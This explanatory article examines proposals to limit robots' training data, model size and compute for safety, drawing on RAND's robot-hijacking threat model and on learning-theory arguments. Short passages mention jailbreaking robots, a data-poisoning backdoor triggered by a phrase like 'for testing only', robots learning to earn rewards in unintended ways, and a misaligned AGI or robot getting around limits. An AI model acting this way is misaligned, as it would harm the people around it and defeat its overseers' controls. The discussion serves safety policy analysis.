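# Restricting what robots may learn: limits on data use and model complexity for safety

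## How robots learn and where limits could apply

Restrictions on robot learning are rules or design choices meant to make a robot safer by limiting what it may learn from data. They concern the robot's controller, or policy, which is the program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Engineers once wrote nearly all controllers by hand. A growing share are now learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from data such as recordings of people steering robot arms, videos of people doing chores, and text and pictures from the web. No engineer has written down in advance everything a learned controller will do.

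The limits take two main forms. A data-use restriction limits which data may train a controller or be combined in one model, or requires developers to remove certain data later. A capability restriction limits what the robot or its model can do, for example by capping the model's generality or size, or the robot's onboard computing or physical power. RAND, a US policy research organisation, has published proposals for both. Whether such limits would work depends on where a robot's abilities come from.

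### Controllers and learning methods

The simplest controllers correct an error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the example of a vehicle's speed control: measure the speed, compare it with the target, and accelerate if it is too low. The standard version, the PID controller, computes its command as

$$\text{command} = P\,e + I \int e\,dt + D\,\dot{e}$$

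where $e$ is the gap between target and measurement, $\dot{e}$ is the speed at which that gap changes, and $P$, $I$ and $D$ are fixed numbers. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. An engineer picks the three numbers and, for simple systems, can prove what follows from them. For a mass that a motor pushes along a line, a PD controller (the same thing without the integral term) is stable whenever both of its numbers are positive.

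The controller and the physical system it moves form a closed loop, because each action changes the next observation. The textbook illustrates why this matters with a robot crossing a grid in wind. If the robot follows a fixed list of moves, it misses the goal once a gust pushes it off its path. If it follows a policy that specifies a move for every square, it still reaches the goal.

Nobody knows how to write such a formula for folding a towel from camera images, so engineers use learning instead. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward $r_t$ at each step. A training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This method has two well-known drawbacks. Someone must define the reward, and the robot may learn to earn it in ways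 the designer did not want. Trial and error on a real machine can also break things or hurt people.

Learning from demonstrations (imitation learning) avoids much of this. Its basic method, behaviour cloning, takes recorded pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, which makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. According to *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot learning library, the method removes the need to design a reward and reduces the risk of exploration.

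In cloning, an early error can take the robot to a state that the demonstrator rarely visited, where *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that another error is more likely. In one remedy, called DAgger, the robot acts, an expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the robot is retrained on those answers. This makes it harder to keep unsafe behaviour out of the training data, because the recordings that teach recovery start from things going wrong. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, likewise note that a robot may need examples of failures and unsafe situations to learn to behave safely in them.

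Most of the recent progress comes from doing this at scale, in two stages. Pretraining fits a large model to broad data, and fine-tuning trains it further on narrower data for a particular job. The result is a robot foundation model, a large model meant for many tasks and often several kinds of robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

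The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a common way to train robots. Developers start with a vision-language model, trained on images and text, because some of its general knowledge survives the conversion to robot control. They reassign the least-used tokens in its vocabulary (the units it reads and writes) to represent robot actions. They then fine-tune the model on recordings of people operating a robot remotely, until it outputs the tokens that reproduce the recorded motions.

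### One model from data to use

The company Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, and its development passes through every point at which a limit could apply.

Robot learning begins with a choice of data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations on many robots, records of earlier models' attempts (including failures), public robot datasets, videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint, and web data such as questions about pictures. A regulator could forbid some of these sources, but the effect on performance would depend heavily on which data was removed. When the team removed the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on new short tasks fell substantially, far more than when it removed a random 20%. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives a cruder comparison from the robot maker Figure,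 which reports that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without its human-behaviour dataset.

A rule could also limit the training mixture, meaning the set of sources and their proportions. It could allow two sources separately but forbid combining them. The clearest example of how much robots now depend on mixing is the earlier model π0.5, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources. Leaving out the data from other kinds of robot clearly hurt performance. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar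 kinds of object on request. A developer's tests may therefore miss some of the harm a mixing rule does to performance.

Then there is the size and type of the model. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Roughly 4 billion belong to a vision-language model that Google had already trained, and 860 million to an "action expert" that produces the movements. In use, the model receives:

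- images from up to four cameras, each with up to six past frames taken a second apart
- the positions of the robot's joints
- a text prompt with the task, the current subtask, and the speed and quality wanted
- optionally, generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a chunk of 50 future actions. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then requests a new chunk. Most of the team's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second and the model receives new observations every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. At the lowest level, a simple PD controller still uses the old formula to turn each target into motor commands.

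This design shows why a cap on model size is hard to write. The pictures of the desired scene come from a separate image generator that started out as a 14-billion-parameter model, nearly three times the size of π0.7. Under a limit of, say, 6 billion parameters per controller, the same robot would pass or fail depending on whether the generator counts as part of the controller. Parameter count is also only a rough measure of model complexity, which is the range of behaviours a model can represent.

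After release, developers can keep the model frozen, so that its parameters no longer change, or allow online learning, in which they change while the robot is in use. Even with a frozen model, a robot's behavior can change. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Physical AI*, that stored memory can alter what a robot does next without changing any parameters. A person's instructions can do the same. The π0.7 team "coached" the robot through loading an air fryer, a task for which the team had collected no robot data, by speaking one short instruction at a time. The team then trained a higher-level model on those spoken instructions, and the robot did the task alone, without anyone having recorded a new arm movement.

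Fine-tuning by customers also makes it harder to decide where a limit should apply. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, opened in October 2026, that lets robot builders upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them from its servers. A limit that applied only to the original training would not cover what those customers add.

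Where the computing happens therefore matters too, because a remote host can refuse a request, inspect uploaded data or withdraw a model. The Physical AI Safety Institute still expects developers to move computation onto the robot, since connections lag and drop out, and warns that this makes models harder to secure against hacking and removal of safeguards. Sinha and colleagues observe that remote hosting has its own security problem, since an attacker can tamper with the link. Delay seems more manageable, at least for π0.7, which was trained with simulated lags of up to 240 milliseconds.

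The last two points lie outside the learned model. An operator can restrict the permitted tasks, for instance by accepting only instructions on a list. Without a list, the training data are a poor guide to which tasks the robot will perform. π0.7's training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, yet it could do the reverse on request when it also had generated pictures of the goal. An operator can also restrict the permitted movements with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes or blocks unsafe ones. Such filters are not standard. Black and colleagues, for example, sent π0.5's targets straight to PD controllers without collision detection.

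### Accidents, misuse and proof

A limit can serve three quite different aims, and a good argument for one is often no argument for the others.

Accidents are harms that nobody wants, so a user would gladly accept a warning or refusal that prevents one. Misuse involves a person who wants the harm, will rephrase a refused request, and may try to retrain the model. A safeguard that works nine times in ten is therefore worth having against accidents, but it may be worth very little against a patient attacker.

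A separate goal is to make a robot's behaviour provable. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. People who want it have a reason to prefer small, frozen controllers, whatever they think about limits on data. But a proof covers only the stated property. Sinha and colleagues contrast physical safety, which engineers can define as staying out of a set of bad physical states, with what they call semantic safety, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Decades of mathematics exist for physical safety, but they consider it infeasible even to list all the constraints for semantic safety.

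Misalignment, where a robot acts against people's values despite an innocent request, fits this scheme poorly. As in an accident, the user does not intend the harm. But if a model were pursuing a harmful goal, it might find ways around a limit, as a hostile user would.

### The kitchen robot

In an example adapted from Sinha and colleagues, a household robot has learned from demonstrations to open bottles and to pour. It also knows about cleaning products from its web pretraining, including that bleach and ammonia both clean well. These skills and this knowledge are each harmless alone, but together they allow the robot to pour both products into one sink, which gives off toxic chloramine gas.

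Researchers have tested how AI planners handle requests that could lead them to mix ammonia and bleach. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a test that presents a picture of a dirty sink with labelled bottles of both chemicals beside it, and an instruction to scrub the sink clean with the cleaners available. The baseline vision-language model interpreted this as a reason to use all the cleaners. A version with a rule-based checker, which had an explicit rule against ammonia near bleach, rejected the task as ambiguous and dangerous. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests, includes a more direct test that orders a household robot to mix the two.

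Both tests cover only planning, without moving a robot arm. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) runs robot models in closed loop in 91 hazardous simulated scenes, but its simulated objects have no contents, and its developers had to leave out hazards such as chemical burns. None of these tests shows how often a VLA would actually pour the second bottle.

What would each limit have to remove?

A developer could delete all demonstrations of pouring or opening bottles from the training data, but the robot could then no longer serve a glass of juice. Deleting only the recordings that show cleaning products would preserve more useful skills, but the robot could probably still open bleach, because a bleach bottle opens much like any other. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that were new to π0.7. They also acknowledge that they cannot say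 for certain which tasks are unseen in a dataset this large, so an inspector would struggle to confirm that the deletion had worked.

The other candidate for deletion is knowledge of cleaning products, but here preventing accidents conflicts with preventing misuse. The sink test's developers attribute the baseline's failure to too little chemical knowledge. A robot that has never learned what ammonia is cannot recognise the danger, so this deletion would tend to make the accident more likely. It might hinder a lazy misuser, but not one who says "open the white bottle, pour it into the sink, now the blue one", since following those steps takes no chemistry. Deletion is also difficult in practice because robot developers often cannot see what data the vision-language model they started from was trained on.

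A mixing rule would have to prevent any one model from having both the product knowledge and the pouring skill. It is meant to prevent stitching, in which a model joins parts of different recorded examples into a behaviour that no single example shows. The rule would prohibit ordinary VLAs, which are designed to combine web knowledge with movement. A developer could comply by putting the knowledge in a separate planner that sends written instructions to a pouring model, but those instructions would still combine the knowledge and the skill in a dangerous way.

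To stop a robot from planning a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, a limit on its model's size or type would have to remove its ability to interpret "clean the sink". A small controller that only pours from the bottle in a marked spot would never plan such a mixture, but it would still pour ammonia if somebody put that bottle there.

Freezing the model preserves the value of a test. If the developer checked the bleach case and the robot refused, later training cannot undo that result. But freezing doesn't remove any of the ingredients, which are all present on the day of release. A cap on onboard computing also removes nothing by itself, though it may push the developer towards a smaller model or towards a remote one, where a host could screen requests.

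A list of permitted tasks would have to exclude either cleaning with chemicals or any instruction as loose as "use the cleaners available". Checking each step separately would miss the danger, because pouring either bleach or ammonia into a sink is normal, but mixing them produces toxic gas. π0.7's visual memory covers only about six seconds, so it would not include bleach that someone poured an hour earlier.

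Limits on movement are least effective in this case. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and uses little force, and the motion is the same as for pouring water. To stop the pour, a safety filter would need to identify both the liquid in the bottle and the liquid already in the sink. Cameras can read a label, but people sometimes refill bottles with something else, and a robot with no sense of smell has no other way to identify the contents.

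## Policy proposals to limit robot capabilities and data

The bleach example is an accident, since nobody in the house wants toxic gas. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses the danger of an attacker taking control of a very large number of robots at once. Many of the limits it proposes are hard to understand without that attacker in mind.

### The hijacking threat

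Robots are controlled by computers, so people can hack them much as they hack other computers. The harm a hacked robot can do depends on its capabilities, and several companies now want to sell humanoids that can do nearly any physical job. If millions of these are used in homes and workplaces, and many share a flaw, one attacker could take control of all those robots with a single malicious update. Vermeer and colleagues also consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. With AGI, the attacker would not need a person to steer each robot.

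The consequences of an attack depend on who the attacker is. An individual might use a robot to stalk or extort somebody, or to cause one mass-casualty event. An organised group could run a terror campaign. A state, or an AGI acting against human wishes, could do something close to waging war. The analysis excludes robots that an enemy state builds and sends into battle. Its worked example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, autonomous vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

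Most of the machines in this example are already specialised, though. A locomotive needs little skill to stop on a railway line, and a delivery van needs no general intelligence to carry a bomb. A humanoid might help load the van, but a limit on generality would leave most of the attack possible, since the catastrophe comes from the number of machines that one attacker can command.

One way to attack a robot is to send harmful instructions to its existing controller. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks and policy, cites research in which commercially available robots were vulnerable to jailbreaking, meaning prompts that talk a language model out of its safety rules. A narrow controller helps against this kind of attack, because a robot that can only vacuum will not follow an order to turn on the gas.

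The other route is to install new software. A narrow controller offers no protection against an attacker who can replace it. Only the robot's body, its chips and the security of its updates can then limit the damage. So restrictions on training data or model complexity, however strict, address only part of the threat that RAND describes.

### From narrow controllers to outright bans

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies in a pyramid, with safe design at the bottom, security above it and law at the top. They then offer nine example policies, but warn that real rules would need careful thought about trade-offs.

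The policy closest to a limit on learning is a ban on AGI in the operating systems that control mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. These systems would instead use narrow AI specialised for navigation and the robot's task. It is unclear how the ban would apply to a model like π0.7. The model cannot do everything a human can, so it is not AGI, but it folds laundry and loads air fryers with the same parameters, so it is hardly narrow either. The proposal does not specify how many tasks a controller can perform before it stops being narrow.

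The ban also has a large gap, because it keeps general models off the robot but lets them generate the narrow controller that runs on it. A companion policy lets AGI build or download robot controllers as long as a human directly authorises and supervises it.

A general model in a data centre could spend weeks producing a controller for a single task, such as lifting patients out of bed. Engineers could then test that controller, freeze it and install it in ten thousand robots. Users could not get those robots to do anything else by talking to them. This approach would keep most of the benefit of narrowness for preventing accidents and for proving properties of the controller.

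The loophole matters more if someone hijacks the robot. An attacker with access to a general model can ask it for a narrow controller that does one harmful task, and running that controller on the robot would comply with the wording of the ban. The ban therefore limits what a robot can do today, but what it could do after its next update depends on who controls the updates.

Human supervision of the generating model is also a weaker check than it appears, because the supervisor would receive a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret. The supervisor would have to rely on tests, which can miss a flaw that appears only in response to a rare trigger. Sinha and colleagues describe how robot models could inherit such flaws from the language models they are built on. Poisoned web data might teach a language model to drop its safety behaviour whenever its input contains a harmless phrase such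 as "for testing only", and a robot model built on it could then have the same weakness.

Several of the other RAND policies try to limit how robots can be updated. Robots would accept software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. They would receive wireless signals only from authorised sources, chiefly a human controller or an oversight body using an encrypted channel.

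These proposals rest on a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, under which a system has only the features its intended use requires. Vermeer and colleagues take the principle from guidance by the US standards institute NIST and apply it to robots. A robot entering a new setting would start with as little capability as possible, and anyone who wanted to add more would have to justify it to a regulator. A robot that never picks anything up would have no hands. Designers would choose speed and torque (turning force) for the specific job, leave out sensors the job does not need, and include only as much processing power as it requires.

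Limiting a robot's capabilities works best when the limits apply to its body, because a hijacker can download a new controller but can't remotely add arms. This is why a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less frightening than a hacked humanoid.

A limit on processing power depends on the wireless ban, because a robot too weak to run a large model can still take orders from one in a data centre. Read strictly, the two rules together would prevent any large general model from controlling a robot, whether on board or remotely. They would also prohibit the remote hosting that Physical Intelligence now sells, and with it the host's chance to screen requests. Yet the same list of policies would require new radio links on every mobile robot for human control, for signals that tell it to keep away from a site, and for emergency shutdown. These links could help stop a dangerous robot, but someone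 who stole the keys to them might also be able to command a great many robots at once.

Limits on speed, range of motion and torque are mostly meant to prevent accidental injuries. For example, a housekeeping robot would move slowly enough not to hurt anyone it bumps into, and an elder-care robot's grip would be too weak to pinch the person it is lifting.

How strict the rules should be depends on where the robot works. A specialised vacuuming robot could go into homes and offices with few or no rules. The same robot might face extra regulation on a military base, and the proposal would ban it from command centres and the Oval Office, because the labour saved there is trivial compared with the risk of spying.

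Only a few combinations of capabilities would be illegal everywhere outside the military. The clearest case is a weaponised, generally capable robot run by AGI. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest possible bans on any civilian robot that carries weapons, on large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing, and on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. They are more hesitant about the combination that worries them most, a mobile robot with dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI, which they say "might need to be banned in some sensitive contexts or regulated carefully". Their hesitation is understandable, since the humanoid industry hopes to sell robots of this kind.

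### RAND's own objections

The authors acknowledge that the capabilities that make a robot dangerous when hijacked also make it useful to its owner, so nearly every restriction costs money. They doubt that policymakers have any comprehensive option without regrets. They also want the United States to stay ahead of China in robotics, partly because Chinese-made robots could be used for spying and sabotage. A limit that made American robots less useful could work against that aim unless it applied equally to imports.

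A ban also raises a compliance problem, because criminals would ignore it and honest companies might design products that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. Under a ban on "onboard AGI", for example, a developer could split one general model into twelve "narrow" ones and add a small program that chooses between them. Inspectors would have to notice this in a very large number of machines, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that inspection might be difficult to scale.

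Limits on a robot's body should be easier to verify than limits on its model. An inspector can count a robot's arms and measure its grip in a few minutes, but cannot tell whether a model is narrow by looking at its parameters. Limits on processing power fall somewhere in between, because a chip is easy to identify but a developer can change how much performance it delivers.

The case for all of these limits is based on scenarios. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely a mass hijacking is, or how much any of the nine policies would reduce the damage. They do a good job of identifying the risk that a limit targets. Least functionality, for example, is a sensible response to an attacker who takes over a robot without modifying it, but a poor one to an owner who mixes up two bottles. Finding out whether a given limit would work requires tests with robots and attackers, and a way to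 measure the harm.

### Caps on computation

A numerical limit would at least be harder to dispute than the word "narrow". In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments set hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer) on the total computation behind any AI model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs.

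Computation appeals to him because authorities can measure it, and because using it in large amounts requires specialised chips that very few companies can make. The chips could also help with enforcement. A chip's response time to a signed message could show roughly where it is, since no reply can travel faster than light. A chip could also block connections to chips not on an approved list, or stop working when its licence expires.

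Aguirre designed his caps to prevent superintelligence, and they are far too high to matter for robots. By his rough conversion, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a robot would need about 100,000 of them on board to exceed the speed cap. The training cap is nearly as hard to reach. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 5 billion parameters, like π0.7, would have to train on about 33 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁷.

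His liability scheme is more relevant. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. Systems that lack one of these properties could return to ordinary fault-based rules. A self-driving car qualifies for those rules because it is narrow, while a general household robot would qualify only as long as it was not very capable. This gives the robot's maker a financial reason to keep it specialised, without forbidding anything. That seems a better fit than a ban for products with benefits as large as RAND expects.

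Suppose, however, that a regulator did want a computation cap for robots and set it much lower. It would still have to deal with algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 AI models, and then related that score to training computation:

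$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $C$ is the capability score, $F$ is the training computation in FLOP, $k$ is how much capability increases with extra computation, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. From three families of Meta's Llama models, the team calculated an average $k$ of 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

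If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, then after $t$ years a fixed cap of $F$ allows models that would originally have required $6^t F$. After two years that is 36 times the cap, so a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ to stay as strict as it was at the start.

The figure of 6 is very uncertain. The three Llama families give different values of $k$, and across them the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no erosion) to 50. Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier figure of about 3 and concludes that inspectors must either monitor a growing amount of computation over time or monitor a large amount from the start. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 for image recognition and concedes that a computation limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable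 systems improved at that rate.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

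| Estimate | Yearly factor | What a fixed cap lets through after two years | Where a 10²⁷ cap would need to be by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small language models | 1.9 | 3.5 times the original | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Keep the Future Human, image recognition | 2.5 | 6.3 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
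| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50 | 2,500 times | 4 × 10²³ |

The experiment's small scale may help explain its low result. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A low cap might therefore lose its effect more slowly than a high one, because it would keep developers at a scale where these improvements barely help. That would favor a cap on robot models, though nobody in this debate has tested it on robots.

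There is already some real evidence of erosion at the frontier. When Aguirre wrote, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any developer had used to train a system. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. So a company could advance the state of the art repeatedly on less than a tenth of Aguirre's allowance. ("Most" leaves room for its largest models to have used more.)

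Anthropic has changed its advice to regulators accordingly. When it supported California's AI safety law SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but someone would have to keep measuring the rate of progress, and the range from 1 to 50 is too wide to base a schedule on.

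In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

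Developers can also make robots more capable without exceeding a cap on the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists improvements that come from outside the base model: giving it more computation while it runs, connecting it to tools, supplying it with specialised data, and putting it in a body with sensors and motors. The paper cites research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have. Specialised data may matter most to robot developers, since recordings of physical work have traditionally been scarcer than computing power. A cap on onboard computing would restrict how much computation the model can use while it runs, as long as the robot could not use computers elsewhere.

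Physical limits remain effective much longer. A motor that cannot exceed a certain torque in 2026 will not exceed it in 2036 either, however good the algorithms become.

### Training data, and the case for more of it

None of RAND's nine policies restricts what data a robot may learn from. Nor do Vermeer and colleagues or Aguirre set a number for the complexity of a robot's model, whether in parameters or by any other measure. Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability and industry standards, which concern the finished robot more than the way it learned. (Binding law on machinery is a separate matter.)

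Developers could easily extend least functionality to data by training a robot only on what its job requires, so a laundry robot would learn only from laundry data. A hijacker who can only send instructions would then have fewer skills to exploit, and a developer with a small dataset could check all of it for poisoning. The obvious drawback is worse performance, given how heavily π0.5 relied on data from outside its own task.

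Sinha and colleagues believe that narrow data would also make robots less safe. They consider data with the broadest coverage of the physical world the most valuable for training. They want it to cover touch and sound as well as images, people behaving naturally around robots, and the whole range of outcomes, including failures and rare or dangerous events. Developers today mostly collect and release examples of experts succeeding, but a robot trained only on successful cooking has never seen what a pan looks like shortly before it catches fire.

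The argument depends on semantic safety, which nobody can reduce to a list of rules. A narrow robot with a good collision checker might avoid hitting people, but it needs general knowledge to recognise the danger of leaving a blanket on a heater or handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Any safety filter needs that knowledge too, and a filter for a robot that does everything would need knowledge of everything the robot does.

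They therefore argue that safety belongs in every stage of the work, from the choice of data to the design of the hardware, and reject the idea that developers can build a capable robot first and make it safe later. In their view, safety often requires adding a capability, such as memory. A robot that remembers loosening the lid of a jar will not pick the jar up by its lid ten minutes later, and one that remembers pouring bleach into the sink this morning might refuse to add ammonia.

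The paper concedes a good deal to the other side. Recording dangerous situations may put people in danger, and the paper considers the safety of this trade-off largely unexplored. Simulation could replace some of the recording, but learned simulators are poor at predicting events they have never seen, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to show the robot something rare. People who collect the data might poison it, or put quantity first because they are paid for it. Web data brings privacy problems and biases, and a developer who builds a robot on a model that somebody else trained on such data may have to remove harmful concepts afterwards. The paper takes no firm position on whether developers should prune a dataset they already have.

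Their case also comes from a position paper, not an experiment. A robot plausibly needs to see failures to avoid them, and the success of DAgger, which trains robots on the situations their own errors lead to, supports this. But DAgger shows only that such data helps a robot complete its task. A robot that has learned which actions hurt people might be better at avoiding them, but also better at carrying them out if someone misuses it.

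Separating the two dangers removes some of the disagreement with RAND. Vermeer and colleagues also want safe design from the beginning, and Sinha and colleagues take hostile users seriously, noting that a robot with more skills offers more to attack. A developer could accept most of both positions by training a model on broad data, then putting it in a slow, weak body with tightly controlled updates.

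Sensors are harder to reconcile with least functionality, under which a kitchen robot gets no sense of smell unless somebody shows that it needs one. Sinha and colleagues want robots to have better touch, hearing, smell and even taste, because no amount of training lets a robot avoid a hazard it cannot perceive. They also acknowledge that every sensor in a home can be used to spy on the people who live there, and mention a robot vacuum that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. A sense of smell might be the only thing that helps with the refilled bottle of bleach, but a hijacker who wants to watch the family would find a camera far more useful than a smell sensor. A regulator who applied least functionality to each sensor separately could therefore reasonably allow the smell sensor and restrict the camera.

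## What learning theory says about limiting model complexity

These policy proposals lack a numerical limit on model complexity. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well results on a limited set of examples predict results on new ones, could in principle supply one. Its best-known theorem favours simple models, but their advantage mostly disappears once someone tests the finished robot.

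### The finite-class bound

Suppose that a robot either succeeds or fails at each trial, and that the trials are independent samples of the conditions it will meet in use. A policy $h$ has a true failure rate $R(h)$, which nobody knows, and an observed failure rate $\hat R(h)$ over $n$ trials. If the developer picked the policy before the trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that they make it look better than it is by $t$ or more:

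$$P\big(R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Training breaks that condition, because the algorithm picks a policy that did well on those same trials, possibly by luck. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, at least one of them will probably get ten heads by chance.

The usual remedy is to ask that the trials flatter none of the policies that training could have picked. Call that set $H$ and the number of policies in it $|H|$. The chance that at least one of them looks too good by $t$ is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in $H$ satisfies

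$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The margin depends on complexity through $\ln|H|$. A description of $b$ bits can specify any one of $2^b$ policies, so $\ln|H| = b\ln 2$. A PID controller whose three numbers take 32 bits each needs 96 bits, rounded here to 100. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 trials, the margin is $\sqrt{(69.3+3.0)/2000}$, or about 0.19. If the controller failed 5% of its training trials, its true failure rate is below about 24%, with 95% confidence.

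A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes 112 billion bits to describe and would need about 10¹² trials for the same margin. A million robots, each running one trial a minute day and night, would take two years to complete them.

But if the developer finishes training, freezes the model and then runs fresh trials, those trials test only one policy. Then $\ln|H| = 0$, and 42 trials are enough whether the policy takes 100 bits or 112 billion bits to describe.

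| Evidence | Logarithm of the number of policies | Trials for a margin of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Training results of a 100-bit policy | 69 | 1,000 |
| Training results of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 10¹² |
| Fresh trials of one finished policy | 0 | 42 |
| Fresh trials of 100 finished policies, keeping the best | 4.6 | 106 |

The theorem is therefore a poor argument for a cap on model size. A regulator who distrusts a large model can demand fresh trials, and a smaller model would need just as many. Changing the model after the trials invalidates the results, which is a reason to freeze it once it has been tested.

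The figure of 10¹² means that the theorem gives no useful guarantee from training results alone, not that a large model is likely to fail. A small margin is also of little use when the observed failure rate is high. For example, a PID controller would fail every time at folding towels, and the theorem would correctly guarantee nothing better.

### The cost of testing for rare failures

A margin of 0.19 is too large to justify putting a robot in a nursery. Serious accidents must be rare, and it takes a lot of data to show that they are.

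If a robot fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. So 42 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of 7%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million. Even that might not be good enough, since a million household robots doing ten tasks a day could still average ten serious failures daily.

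Robot experiments are usually far smaller. *LLMs as MDP Designers*, a 2026 paper on automated robot training, gives a 95% interval for the true success rate that extends down to 72% when all ten trials succeed. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower limit of 83.2%.

Comparing two robots is even harder. Gao and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. By a similar calculation, showing that a cap on model size had cut accidents from two in a thousand trials to one in a thousand would take roughly 23,500 trials of each robot. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite, runs ten trials per task. Its developers warn that when a task's success rate is near 50%, this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way.

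Better scoring can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison that needed 80 trials when judges recorded only success or failure, but 18 when they scored partial progress. Scoring partial progress works for folding a towel, which has a natural scale, but it helps less with an accident that either happens or doesn't.

### Why very large networks often generalise well

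Models with billions of parameters often work on new inputs. Many researchers found this mysterious because the finite-class bound, taken at face value, gives no reason to expect it.

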